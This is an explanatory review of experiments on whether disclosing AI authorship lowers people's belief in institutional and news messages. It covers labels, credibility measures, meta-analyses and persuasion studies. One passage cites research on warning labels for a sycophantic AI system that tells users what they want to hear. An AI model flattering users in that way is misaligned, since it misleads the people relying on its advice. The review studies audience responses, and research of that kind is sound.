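# Does disclosing AI authorship change how much people believe institutional messages?

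## What counts as disclosure, and what counts as belief

AI disclosure is any statement telling an audience that artificial intelligence helped produce a message. For example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says on its website that it sometimes uses generative AI to help create public material such as web pages, social media posts, fact sheets and graphics, and that its experts always review the material. Its research, data and recommendations go through a separate review.

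Health agencies, news organisations and governments elsewhere face the same choice about what to tell the public, and the European Union and China legally require some labelling. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that an average of 24% of survey respondents across nine countries had seen a label on AI-made content in the past week. Since about 2019, researchers have run experiments on how disclosing AI authorship affects belief. Their results conflict, partly because they have tested different kinds of disclosure and measured different kinds of belief.

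### Forms of disclosure

The CDC's notice covers a whole website, so a visitor reading a fact sheet on measles cannot learn from it whether AI had any part in that fact sheet. An AI label sits on the message itself. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a label at the foot of a mock BBC News article, with a sentence naming ChatGPT as the generator of the report next to a round "AI" icon. The two forms can overlap. In *Sidekick Comms bot Offering User-friendly Tips (SCOUT)*, an entry in a government inventory of AI tools, the CDC describes an assistant that drafts public content and says that the website notice goes out with whatever staff produce with it. Experimenters put the disclosure where participants will see it, so their results apply to a site-wide notice only to the extent that visitors find and read it.

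Disclosures also differ in when they come and who makes them. Early disclosure comes with the message, usually from the sender or the platform. Li and Yang (2024), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels*, note that TikTok has begun labelling AI-made posts itself. Late disclosure comes after people have read the message, usually from an outsider such as a journalist, since a sender who kept quiet has little reason to speak up afterwards. Timing and speaker are therefore hard to separate. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment with CDC posts, Long, Oyewole and colleagues simulated late disclosure by telling participants that, according to news reports, the agency had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to say so. That treatment combines late timing, an outside source and an accusation of concealment.

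Finally, disclosures differ in the role they give the AI. "Generated by AI" suggests that a machine did the writing. "Edited by AI" and "AI-assisted" suggest a human draft or a human in charge, and the CDC's "help create", followed by its promise of expert review, suggests still more human involvement. In much real use, a person and an AI both contribute to the text. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI-altered" for a text that a person drafts and a model refines.

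Researchers have done little work on these variations. Licenji and Hoxha (2026), in *When news is “written by artificial intelligence”*, reviewed 47 audience studies of AI in journalism and recorded the type, wording, placement and timing of each disclosure, and whether it mentioned human oversight. Only ten of the studies dealt with disclosure, and only one of those separated it from who or what readers thought the author was.

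### What researchers measure

"Belief" and "trust" cover at least seven outcomes in this literature. Message credibility is how accurate, authentic and believable people rate a particular message. Appelman and Sundar (2016) built the scale from those three adjectives in *Measuring message credibility*, and Long and colleagues average the three ratings into one score. Perceived accuracy is narrower, often measured with a single question about whether the information is correct. The difference matters here because an AI label bears directly on authenticity, and a reader may find a machine-written post less authentic while still accepting every fact in it.

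Source credibility is how trustworthy and expert people consider the organisation named on a message. Institutional trust is broader. It is a person's general readiness to rely on an organisation when they cannot check for themselves, and it rests more on past experience than on the message itself. Studies do not reliably separate these concepts. Joos and colleagues call their measure the trustworthiness of a post, yet three of its four items ask about the author's knowledge, honesty and concern for readers. In *Believing in Credibility Measures*, Hanimann, Heimann and colleagues reviewed 259 quantitative studies published between 1951 and 2018 and found no consensus on how to define or measure credibility.

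Persuasion is a change in a person's own view. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* by asking people to rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after seeing a message. Health campaign researchers often instead ask people to rate how well a message would work, a measure called "perceived message effectiveness". Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier research in which ratings of political content did not necessarily match its power to change minds.

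Other measures do not ask for opinions. Long and colleagues tested learning with two multiple-choice questions on each post and counted clicks on a link to further information. Many studies also ask whether people would share the message, but that depends on more than belief, since people may not share a post they think is accurate for fear of looking careless.

These outcomes can differ, as in this hypothetical study. A county health department posts a warning that carbon monoxide has no smell and advises people to fit an alarm on every floor where they sleep. Half the participants see the original post, and half see it with the words "generated by AI" added.

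| Outcome | What participants rate or do | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message credibility | Rate the post as accurate, authentic and believable (1–7) | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Perceived accuracy | Rate the facts as correct (1–7) | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Persuasion | Change in intention to fit an alarm (0–100) | +9 | +9 |
| Learning | Quiz answers right, out of two | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Sharing | Say they would pass it on | 38% | 32% |
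| Source credibility | Rate the department as trustworthy and expert (1–7) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Institutional trust | General confidence in the department (1–7) | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The whole fall in message credibility could come from one adjective, if "authentic" drops from 6.0 to 5.1 while the other two stay at 6.0. People still fit the alarm, because a gas that nobody can smell is just as deadly whoever wrote the post. A researcher who measured only the top row would report a label penalty, meaning a drop in a measured outcome when the same message carries an AI label, but one who measured only persuasion would not. If the post went out unlabelled and a newspaper revealed the AI's role a week later, readers would already have learned the advice, and any damage would more likely appear in the two bottom rows.

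Wang and colleagues studied 3,861 British adults who read an article on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and interest in the policy by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, but it did not detectably change support for the policy or general concern about misinformation.

### The standard experiment

Most of the experiments use the same design as Gallegos and colleagues, who recruited 1,601 Americans and gave each an AI-written message on one of four policy questions, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. The wording of each message stayed the same, but participants were randomly told that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its author. Because assignment was random, the groups differ only by chance in age, politics or attitude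 to technology, so any difference in their responses larger than chance would produce must come from the label.

The researchers then checked whether participants believed the label. Of those shown the AI label, 94.6% did, as did 89.3% of those shown the human label. Without such a check, a finding of no difference could simply mean that people scrolled past the label. Some researchers also repeat the analysis without the participants who disbelieved the label. But people who doubt a human byline may be unusually suspicious, and dropping them can undo the balance that random assignment created. Gallegos and colleagues report both analyses. Removing the 86 doubters widened the gap in persuasion between the AI and human labels from about 1.0 to 1.8 points out of 100.

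The size of any penalty also depends on the baseline, the message that researchers compare with the labelled one. Suppose readers rate a post 5.7 with an AI label, 6.0 with no label and 6.2 with a human expert's name. The penalty is 0.3 against the unlabelled post and 0.5 against the expert's post, but the larger figure includes the 0.2 that the expert's name added.

An unlabelled message is not a neutral baseline either, because readers guess who wrote it. In the unlabelled group studied by Gallegos and colleagues, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. If more people come to suspect that unlabelled messages are AI-written, they may believe those messages less, and the measured penalty for disclosure may shrink even if opinions of AI stay the same. Gallegos and colleagues argue that the unlabelled message is the right comparison for judging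 a labelling rule, since most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled.

Holding the text constant isolates the effect of the label but leaves the quality of AI writing untested. Some participants in these studies read a false label. Gallegos and colleagues credited AI-written text to a human expert. Long and colleagues took real CDC posts, which to their knowledge involved no AI, and labelled some of them as AI-generated. Neither design can show whether an agency that switched to AI would write better or worse messages.

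Measuring the effect of AI-written text itself takes an experiment in which the text varies and no label appears. Joos and colleagues had 214 people rate human-written LinkedIn posts and AI-altered versions, all unlabelled. They found no detectable difference in trustworthiness or transparency, and participants identified the altered posts with 49% accuracy, which is about chance. The effects of the text and the label can be opposite. Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, describe an earlier study in which messages from GPT-3, a language model from 2020, scored higher than the CDC's own when nobody knew the source. Messages with an AI label scored lower than messages with a CDC label or none. An agency that adopts AI and discloses it gets the sum of both effects, but a label experiment measures only the effect of disclosure.

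### Reading the numbers

Because studies use different rating scales, researchers often convert their results into standard deviation (SD) units. The standard deviation is the typical spread of answers around the average. If a label lowers ratings from 5.5 to 5.2 on a 7-point scale, and answers typically spread by 1.2 points, the effect is 0.3 divided by 1.2, or 0.25 SD. A 5-point drop on a 100-point scale with a spread of 20 is also 0.25 SD. *Effect size*, a short statistical primer, sets out a convention in which 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If answers follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.25 SD means that about 60% of the unlabelled group score above the labelled group's average, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

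Converting a drop in ratings to SD units can exaggerate the drop for trusted senders. When most people give ratings near the top of the scale, their answers vary less, so the same raw drop equals more SDs. *Under my umbrella* examines this distortion for rating scales in general. In the experiment by Long and colleagues, message credibility averaged 6.12 out of 7 with an SD of 0.83, while ratings of the CDC's trustworthiness had an SD of 1.43. A drop of 0.2 points would be 0.24 SD on the first measure and 0.14 SD on the second.

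Every estimate is uncertain, and researchers express that uncertainty as a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes that remain plausible given the data. For the 0.3-point drop, with 300 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.11 to a drop of 0.49. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that if researchers ran many sound studies, 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect. The 95% is not the probability that any single interval contains it.

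Researchers call a result statistically significant when a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the label did nothing. This usually means that the 95% interval excludes zero. If the same invented experiment were run with 75 people in each group and the drop were again 0.3, the interval would stretch from a rise of 0.08 to a drop of 0.68. It would include zero, so the result would not be significant, even though the estimated effect is the same in both experiments. Greenland and colleagues warn against reading such a pair as a conflict, and against counting non-significant studies as votes for "no effect". Five studies that each just miss significance can together provide strong evidence of an effect.

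A nonsignificant result is not enough to show that a label has no meaningful effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, advises researchers to decide in advance on the smallest effect that matters and then check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Suppose a health department would ignore any drop in belief smaller than 0.2 points. A study with 75 people per group finds no difference, but its interval runs from −0.38 to 0.38, so the drop could be nearly twice the department's limit. A study with 1,200 people per group finds a drop of 0.05, with an interval from a drop of 0.15 to a rise of 0.05. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the larger study rules out a drop that would matter to the department.

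The same reading applies to published findings. Gallegos and colleagues planned their sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in persuasion between the AI and human labels. The human expert label did 1.04 points better than the AI label, a non-significant difference, with an interval from 2.89 points in the expert's favour to 0.80 in the AI's. The messages moved people by 9.74 points on average, so the interval includes a loss of almost a third of that effect. The AI label did an estimated 0.11 points better than no label, and the largest loss within that interval was 1.73 points.

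## The case that labels lower belief

The case rests on standard experiments that change only the label. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that an AI label lowered the perceived accuracy of both true and false headlines, including those written by people. Wang and colleagues found the same for a full article in a random sample of British adults. The drops are small, but labels apply to accurate messages as well as inaccurate ones, and Wang and colleagues warn that legally requiring labels could weaken trust in factually correct information.

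### Why a label might lower belief

Most readers judge the quality of a news report or health post by cues, such as the sender's name, rather than by checking each fact. An AI label is another cue. As *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out, a label puts a text in a category but gives no evidence about the text itself. Its effect therefore depends on what readers already believe about that category.

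Waddell (2025), in *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic*, describes one way readers can judge a story by the category of its source, a mental rule of thumb called the machine heuristic. The reader sees that a machine was behind the story, recalls a stock belief about machines, such as that they have no opinions, and concludes that the story must be objective, without having to examine it.

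In that form the heuristic raises belief. It lowers belief only if people think of something less flattering about AI, for instance that chatbots make things up. Early research has examples of both. Altay and Gilardi describe a 2014 experiment by van der Kaa and Krahmer in which Dutch journalists preferred articles labelled as human-written, while other Dutch participants tended to prefer those labelled as computer-generated. The choice of topics may explain some of the favourable results. Most early studies, according to *Understanding and Perception of Automated Text Generation among the Public*, used subjects full of numbers, such as weather forecasts, earthquake reports and financial results, where accuracy counts for more than style. Those results may not apply to a different kind of text, such as an appeal to vaccinate a child.

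Wang and colleagues favour algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm's output less than a person's, as an explanation. On their account, the label reminds readers that an algorithm wrote the message, and their attention moves from its substance to the reliability of its author. Earlier research suggests that the aversion is strongest when people have an algorithm's past mistakes in mind and when the task calls for judgement. Lim and Schmälzle's *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* cites an experiment in which people clicked more often on an advertisement for a human adviser than on one for an algorithm when the advice was about dating, but not when it was about money.

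Readers may also infer from an AI label that nobody took trouble over the text. Someone who writes to urge vaccination has presumably thought about the reader, checked the facts and meant the advice. Readers who learn that an AI wrote the appeal may conclude that none of this happened and give it less weight, even if its facts are right. The evidence for this inference is indirect. *Working with AI to persuade* (Karinshak, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people believed that AI cannot form goals or intentions. In that research, labelling a health message as AI-generated helped only when the message explained how to do something, not why to do it. The paper also cites a study in which COVID-19 figures credited to AI made people less willing to wear masks or keep their distance, because readers thought of the figures as numbers rather than human lives.

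According to Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, a 2026 paper by Raj, Berg and Seamans provides evidence that people are persistently biased against creative work disclosed as AI-made because they see it as less authentic. Authenticity matters far more to a poem than to a notice about flu jabs, so that result may not carry over to institutional messages. Altay and Gilardi's second experiment is more relevant. They found that readers were sceptical because they assumed AI had done the whole job unsupervised.

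These explanations overlap, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate them. One result fits poorly with algorithm aversion. Before the article, a random half of the participants read a short, neutral introduction to generative AI, which mentioned that news outlets had started using it. The researchers expected this to deepen the label penalty. Instead, the penalty for perceived accuracy shrank by 0.16 points on the five-point scale, from roughly 0.24 without the introduction to roughly 0.08 with it. The fieldwork took place in mid-2024, when 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI or were unsure. The researchers suggest that part of the penalty came from unfamiliarity rather than a firm belief that AI text is inaccurate. If so, that part should fade as people get used to AI, though this is a single result from one experiment on one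 policy.

### Headlines

Altay and Gilardi ran their first experiment in late summer 2023 with 1,976 Americans. Each participant saw 16 news stories laid out like Facebook posts, with a headline and a picture but no named source. Half the stories were true and taken from mainstream outlets, and half were false and taken from fact-checking sites. Each story had its original headline and one that ChatGPT wrote from the article's text, and each participant saw only one of the two. Half the participants rated how accurate each headline was, and the other half rated how likely they were to share it, both on six-point scales.

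The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups that saw different labels. One group saw none. The "correct" group saw the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" on every AI-written headline. Since no platform could label headlines this reliably, a "missing" group saw the label on only half of the AI-written headlines. A "noisy" group saw it on half of the AI-written headlines and, wrongly, on half of the human-written ones. The last group saw a "False" label on the false headlines and no mention of AI.

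| Headlines compared | Outcome | Change (six-point scale) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, all labelled, against the group with no labels | Accuracy | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.08 |
| AI-written, all labelled, against the group with no labels | Sharing | −0.12 | −0.34 to 0.10 |
| AI-written, labelled against unlabelled within the noisy group | Both | −0.20 | −0.28 to −0.11 |
| Human-written, wrongly labelled as AI, against the group with no labels | Both | −0.18 | −0.31 to −0.06 |
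| False headlines labelled "False", against the group with no labels | Both | −0.56 | −0.70 to −0.42 |

The human-written headlines are the strongest evidence here. When the researchers mislabelled them as AI-generated, belief in them fell about as much as it did for the labelled AI-written headlines, so ChatGPT's wording could not have caused the drop. This matters in practice because any platform that tries to detect AI text will sometimes label a person's work as AI-generated.

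The evidence on sharing is weaker because the interval includes zero, although the drop in sharing does not differ significantly from the drop in accuracy. Participants also had little room to become less willing to share, since their average rating was only 2.29 out of 6 and 6.7% gave every headline the lowest score.

Participants rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones, and the AI label lowered accuracy ratings by about a sixth of that difference. Averaged over both outcomes, the "False" label had more than three times the effect of the AI label, so readers did not treat "AI-generated" as meaning "untrue". Without any labels, participants rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human originals, and the AI label roughly cancelled this gain from wording.

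Later studies of news have mostly confirmed the drop. Wang and colleagues found a drop in perceived accuracy of about 4% of their scale's range. Altay and Gilardi's drop of 0.21 points on a six-point scale is also about 4% of the range, although the British participants read a whole article and the Americans read headlines. In a 2026 experiment, Park and Molla found that the label lowered credibility in every news topic they tested, while its effects on readability and newsworthiness varied by topic. Disclosure may also reduce trust in whoever makes it. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which disclosing AI use lowered people's trust in the person or organisation disclosing it.

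The size of the drop depends partly on what else readers see. Altay and Gilardi report that Longoni and colleagues, in a 2022 study of headlines, found a drop of 1.9 percentage points when participants saw only one kind of label, and 3.6 points when they saw some headlines credited to AI and others to humans. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes a related result from Jakesch and colleagues, who used Airbnb profiles that were all human-written. Crediting the profiles to AI lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of AI-written and human-written ones. Experiments on social media feeds, which contain such a mixture, may therefore overstate the drop for a health agency's website that has the same notice on every page.

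### Vaccination and vaping messages

Public health researchers began studying labels while testing whether language models could help write campaigns. Karinshak and colleagues used GPT-3 to write messages in favour of COVID-19 vaccination. Some were persuasive, but one told people to take the information from the vaccine insert to their doctor. The researchers tested only the good messages, which scored higher than the CDC's own.

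Karinshak and colleagues then added labels naming sources such as the CDC, doctors or AI. Participants rated messages lower when the label named AI, even though they preferred the texts GPT-3 had written. They also rated AI-labeled messages lower than unlabeled ones, so the CDC's standing cannot explain the whole penalty. The researchers concluded that health officials should use AI under close supervision to help with their messages, not to automate them.

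Lim and Schmälzle tested the same idea on anti-vaping messages, with labels that were always true. They took 15 messages from Bloom, an open language model released in 2022, and 15 real tweets, and asked 142 Americans aged 18 to 24 to rate all 30. Half the participants saw the source of each message. Each rating averaged three items, such as whether the message made the reader worry about the health effects of vaping, on a five-point scale. The researchers repeated the experiment with 183 adults of all ages in Michigan.

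| Average rating (1–5) | Source hidden | Source shown |
|---|---|---|
| Young adults, AI messages | 4.31 | 4.23 |
| Young adults, human tweets | 4.18 | 4.21 |
| All adults, AI messages | 4.08 | 4.10 |
| All adults, human tweets | 3.92 | 4.00 |

Among the young adults, the AI messages led by 0.13 points when readers didn't know the source and by 0.02 when they did. The lead shrank by a statistically significant amount, but the 0.08-point fall in the AI messages' own ratings was not significant, so the experiment does not establish that the labels made readers think worse of those messages. All the ratings were near the top of the scale.

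The young adults also ranked the 30 messages from best to worst, and the labels made no significant difference to the rankings. The AI messages ranked slightly ahead of the tweets in both groups, by a median of 0.87 places when the source was hidden and 0.6 when it was shown. Ratings can fall without rankings changing, because a reader can rate every AI message slightly lower and still put the same ones on top. Lim and Schmälzle suggest a simpler explanation, that ranking 30 messages was too tiring to do carefully.

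For the wider group of adults, they replaced the ranking with a choice of the best five messages, and the pattern reversed. The labels had no detectable effect on the ratings of AI messages, whatever people's general attitude to AI. But participants with an average level of negative feeling towards AI chose about 2.1 AI messages out of five when they knew the source and about 2.6 when they did not, a significant difference. Campaign staff choose messages in much the same way, picking a few from a large pool. However, each experiment had fewer than 200 people, and the effect appeared once in the ratings and once in the choices, so this is weak evidence that labels generally make people favour AI health messages less.

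Newer health experiments have found less evidence that labels lower belief. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements*, a randomised trial from 2025, tested advertisements that researchers made with AI and help from young people. Source labels had no significant association with any of five measures of perceived effectiveness, and the result was similar among the 462 participants (75%) who passed a check that they had taken in the label. In *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, König, Podszun and colleagues (2026) gave 774 people short texts on nutrition. Telling them that AI had produced a text did not change how trustworthy they rated it, or how willing they were to act on it or pass it on.

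König and colleagues also found that only 41.5% of the people told about the AI had noticed the disclosure. If the label lowered scores by 0.2 points among readers who noticed it and had no effect on the rest, the average drop would be about 0.08 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The result is therefore weak evidence about attentive readers, but better evidence about what happens when an agency discloses its use of AI in a line that most people skip.

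### Pooling the studies

*Automated Journalism* (Graefe and Bohlken, 2020), a meta-analysis of 12 studies with 4,473 participants, found no difference in credibility between automated and human-written news, though readers rated the human-written articles much more readable. The analysis combined descriptive studies with experiments and compared different texts as well as different labels. The automated articles came from systems older than ChatGPT.

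In *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, Wang and Huang (2024) reviewed 30 experiments and found that crediting an article to a machine slightly lowered its credibility. They found no overall effect on people's broader evaluations of the news, but evaluations were lower when the article covered social or political topics. Kim, Lee and Park have since pooled 41 effects from 31 studies of news and found a small but statistically significant penalty for both message and source credibility. They used a human label as the baseline, which tends to enlarge the penalty.

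The two reviews differ on the role of the real author. Wang and Huang found a larger drop in general evaluations when a machine had written the article, while Kim and colleagues found a larger drop in credibility when a person had. Both could be right because they measured different outcomes, but neither result is a firm basis for predicting how a label would affect a text that a human wrote and an AI edited.

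The largest meta-analysis is also the least specific to messages. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 effects from 172 studies in 72 articles, with 76,142 participants. It covers consumers' responses to AI in general, including how they feel about it, whether they use it and how competent they think it is, in areas such as business operations, entertainment, finance and healthcare. Its "AI label" is the type of AI people responded to, such as an algorithm, an assistant or a robot, not a notice on a message. The average effect is therefore not an estimate of the label penalty, though it helps show how much aversion to AI varies.

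That average is −0.21 SD (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14), so people respond slightly worse to AI than to a human equivalent on average. The confidence interval describes only the average, while the prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall. It runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so people strongly dislike AI in some settings and clearly prefer it in others.

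The gap between the two intervals comes from real variation in the effect. The analysis estimates a variance of 0.11 between articles and 0.14 between effects within the same article, for a total of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true effects follow a bell curve centred on −0.21, zero lies 0.42 standard deviations above the centre, and about 34% of the curve lies above zero. People would therefore respond better to AI than to a human in roughly a third of settings. In more than a quarter of settings, the effect would be worse than −0.5, a medium-sized loss. Further studies would make the estimate of the average more precise, but they would not reduce this spread, because it reflects differences between settings.

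Experiments support the claim that labels lower belief on average, especially for the credibility of news, but the effects vary too widely for the average to predict what a particular label will do to a particular message. A health department that expected its own label to have an effect of −0.21 would be using a number that describes few actual settings, since only about 15% of the curve lies within 0.1 of it.

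Some of the spread comes from the breadth of the pool. Robots drew a much worse response (−0.83) than algorithms (−0.24), and a set of studies confined to labels on text would probably vary less. But label effects also vary in research on a narrower topic, misinformation made with generative AI. The Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026) presents a meta-analysis of this research by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a body that reviews research on information and misinformation. The meta-analysis covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, though only part of it concerns labels. On average, labels modestly lowered the perceived credibility of the misinformation, but the effects varied widely between formats, designs and contexts. The IPIE advises against relying on labels alone. Labels on misinformation are meant to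 lower its credibility, so variable effects make them unreliable protection. For an agency with accurate messages, the same variability makes the loss of credibility hard to predict.

Several features of a study help predict its result. In the consumer pool, the average was −0.27 when researchers compared AI with a human expert and about zero when they compared it with a non-expert. Readers of a CDC fact sheet probably assume that an expert wrote it, so the expert comparison is the closer match for institutional messages. Aversion was also twice as large when the same people judged both AI and a human as when each person judged only one (−0.38 against −0.19), which is consistent with the results for mixed sets of headlines and profiles.

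The average has also moved closer to zero, from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. For judgements of quality and competence, which are closer to belief than feelings are, the later average was 0.02, not significantly different from zero. If the overall average is now −0.12 and the spread has not changed, people respond better to AI in about 40% of settings, up from a third. However, the newest articles in that pool date from 2023, and experiments on labelled news have not shown the same shift so far. Altay and Gilardi in 2023, Wang and colleagues in 2024, and Park and Molla in 2026 all found that readers rated news lower when it carried the label.

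## The case that labels change ratings but not minds

A reader can think less of a message and still be persuaded by it. The meta-analyses of labelled news mostly pooled ratings of credibility and quality, so they cannot show whether a label stops a message from changing people's views. Gallegos and colleagues argue that researchers should measure persuasion directly, by asking people what they think of the issue. Studies that have done this with written arguments have mostly found that labels did not detectably reduce persuasion.

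### How ratings and views separate

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of an article on universal basic income on British adults. One described only the benefits, and the other added critics' worries about cost, work and prices. Readers of the one-sided version had less confidence in its accuracy, by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, but were more likely to support the policy, by 0.31 points. The comparison did not involve AI, but it shows that one version of a text can be more persuasive than another even when readers have less confidence in its accuracy.

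One reason may be that readers use different information to judge a text's accuracy than to judge the policy it argues for. They have good reason to ask who wrote a text when judging its accuracy, but they can judge the policy by the arguments they have just read, which are no better or worse because a machine put them together. If so, an AI label should lower ratings more than it reduces persuasion, and it should reduce persuasion least when a message gives its reasons.

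In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) reported two experiments with 1,223 people. They used ChatGPT to write a biased article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The article swayed readers whether the byline named ChatGPT or a person. Some participants first read a warning that AI text can be biased or false. This warning lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their answers about the economy. The first experiment had only about 100 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

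A warning that a message is fake may leave much of its influence intact. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people AI-made videos of someone appearing to confess to a crime or a moral lapse. The videos still influenced viewers who had read beforehand that they were fake. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI system that tells users what they want to hear. Labels warning of this tendency lowered users' trust in the system by 0.11 to 0.18 SD but had limited effect on how far its advice swayed them. A plain notice that the system was an AI had no detectable effect even on users' ratings.

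### Four policy messages

The most direct test of a label on written arguments is the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, which measured each person's view before and after reading. They took four claims from other researchers' set on newly emerging issues: that geoengineering is too risky to consider, that importing drugs endangers safety, that colleges should pay athletes salaries, and that social media platforms should be liable for harmful posts. Few people hold firm views on these subjects, so a message could change their minds and a label could reduce that change.

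In June 2024, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a statement of about 100 words for each claim. They instructed it to include two expert sources of data and a quotation from an expert, and they corrected factual errors by hand.

The label was hard to miss. People in the AI group read that their information came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy". They picked one of ten models by number, and that number appeared again above the message. The human group chose among ten policy experts in the same way. Across the two groups, 92.0% were counted as believing the label, but the test was lenient. It included people who named the wrong author if they said they had not wondered about the author before the researchers asked.

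Support rose by 9.44 points with the AI label, 10.73 with the human label and 9.35 with no label. Average ratings of the message's accuracy were also close, at 63.5, 64.8 and 63.9 out of 100. None of the differences was significant.

The label in this experiment did not detectably lower either ratings or views, so the experiment does not show a label lowering ratings while leaving views alone. Compared with no label, the 95% interval for the label's effect on accuracy ratings runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 2.0. That excludes a loss of 4% of the scale, which is the drop Altay and Gilardi found for headlines and Wang and colleagues found for an article. Something about these messages or this label seems to have kept even the ratings from falling.

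### How large a loss the data allow

The table sets the bottom of each interval against the average shift of 9.74 points that the messages produced.

| Participants and baseline | Effect of AI label on persuasion (points) | 95% confidence interval | Largest loss, as a share of 9.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, against the human label | −1.04 | −2.89 to 0.80 | 30% |
| Everyone, against no label | +0.11 | −1.73 to 1.96 | 18% |
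| Without those who doubted the label, against the human label | −1.82 | −3.74 to 0.10 | 38% |
| Without those who doubted the label, against no label | −0.09 | −1.96 to 1.78 | 20% |
| Older half, against the human label | −3.13 | −5.80 to −0.46 | 60% |
| Older half, against no label | −1.36 | −4.01 to 1.29 | 41% |

The data rule out a large average loss from labeling but not a modest one. Both intervals for the full sample exclude a loss of half the messages' effect (4.87 points), but a loss of a tenth of the effect (about one point) is well within both. With the precision Gallegos and colleagues achieved, an experiment would need about 3,700 people in each group, instead of about 530, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point loss. For an institution's leaflet, where a human expert is the closer comparison, the possible loss may be nearer to 30% than to 18%.

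The experiment's only sign of a penalty is a weak one, among older readers. Among participants above the median age, the AI label did 3.13 points worse than the human label, and the difference remained significant after a correction for testing two age groups. In the same group, the AI label did not do significantly worse than no label. A direct test of whether the label's effect changed with age also fell just short of significance (p = 0.073). The researchers compared the labels in 12 subgroups, each against two baselines, and about one of those 24 comparisons would reach significance by chance. Still, vaccination campaigns often address older people, so a larger experiment with older participants would be worth running.

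Gallegos and colleagues seem to have changed their view on whether a modest loss would matter. In a 2025 preprint, they wrote that any effect a larger study might find would be too small to be a main reason for or against labelling. In the published paper, they say instead that small effects could matter across large populations, for instance in public health.

Stanford HAI's policy brief *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025) presents the result as a weakness of labels, since a label that leaves a message just as persuasive does little to counter propaganda. The same result is reassuring for a health agency that worries a label will make its accurate advice less persuasive.

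### A label that lowered one answer and not the other

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of the gap, because their label did lower ratings. Perceived accuracy fell by 0.16 points, while support for universal basic income, also measured on a five-point scale, fell by only 0.02, with an interval for the change of about −0.11 to 0.07. The difference between the two falls is 0.14 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.25 if the estimates are treated as independent. The real interval is probably narrower, because the same people answered both questions. The label therefore appears to have affected accuracy ratings more than support.

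Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy reflects stable political beliefs, which a single article rarely shifts. This is probably not the full explanation, because in their own data the one-sided version raised support by 0.31 points compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.30 points without the AI label and 0.31 with it, so people's views responded to the article's content but not detectably to its label. However, the interval for the label's effect on this difference is wide, from a loss of 0.16 to a gain of 0.19, so the label could have removed about half of the difference.

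The researchers also did not measure support for the policy before people read the article, so they could not tell how much the article changed anyone's view. The experiment covered only one policy, which British readers may already have known about from news of trials.

The drop in interest that Wang and colleagues found could reduce persuasion outside an experiment. Someone scrolling past a labelled post may decide not to open it, and then its arguments can't have any effect. Survey experiments that require everyone to read the message don't measure this loss.

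### Conversations

Researchers can also test the effect of labels by giving the same persuasive chatbot different identities. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) recruited 955 people who believed either a conspiracy theory or some other claim that most experts reject. GPT-4o used facts and evidence to try to talk each person out of the belief in a two-round conversation. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert.

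Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in the other claims by about 5. Neither the speaker's identity nor a more human conversational style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people, and that a human who presented them equally well would be just as persuasive.

The comparison has two weaknesses. In the "expert" group, only 45% of participants later described their partner in words that clearly implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. The dropout rate was also higher in the expert group (47.5%) than in the AI group (42.7%). The result held both when the researchers assumed nobody who dropped out had changed their mind and when they excluded people who had detected the AI.

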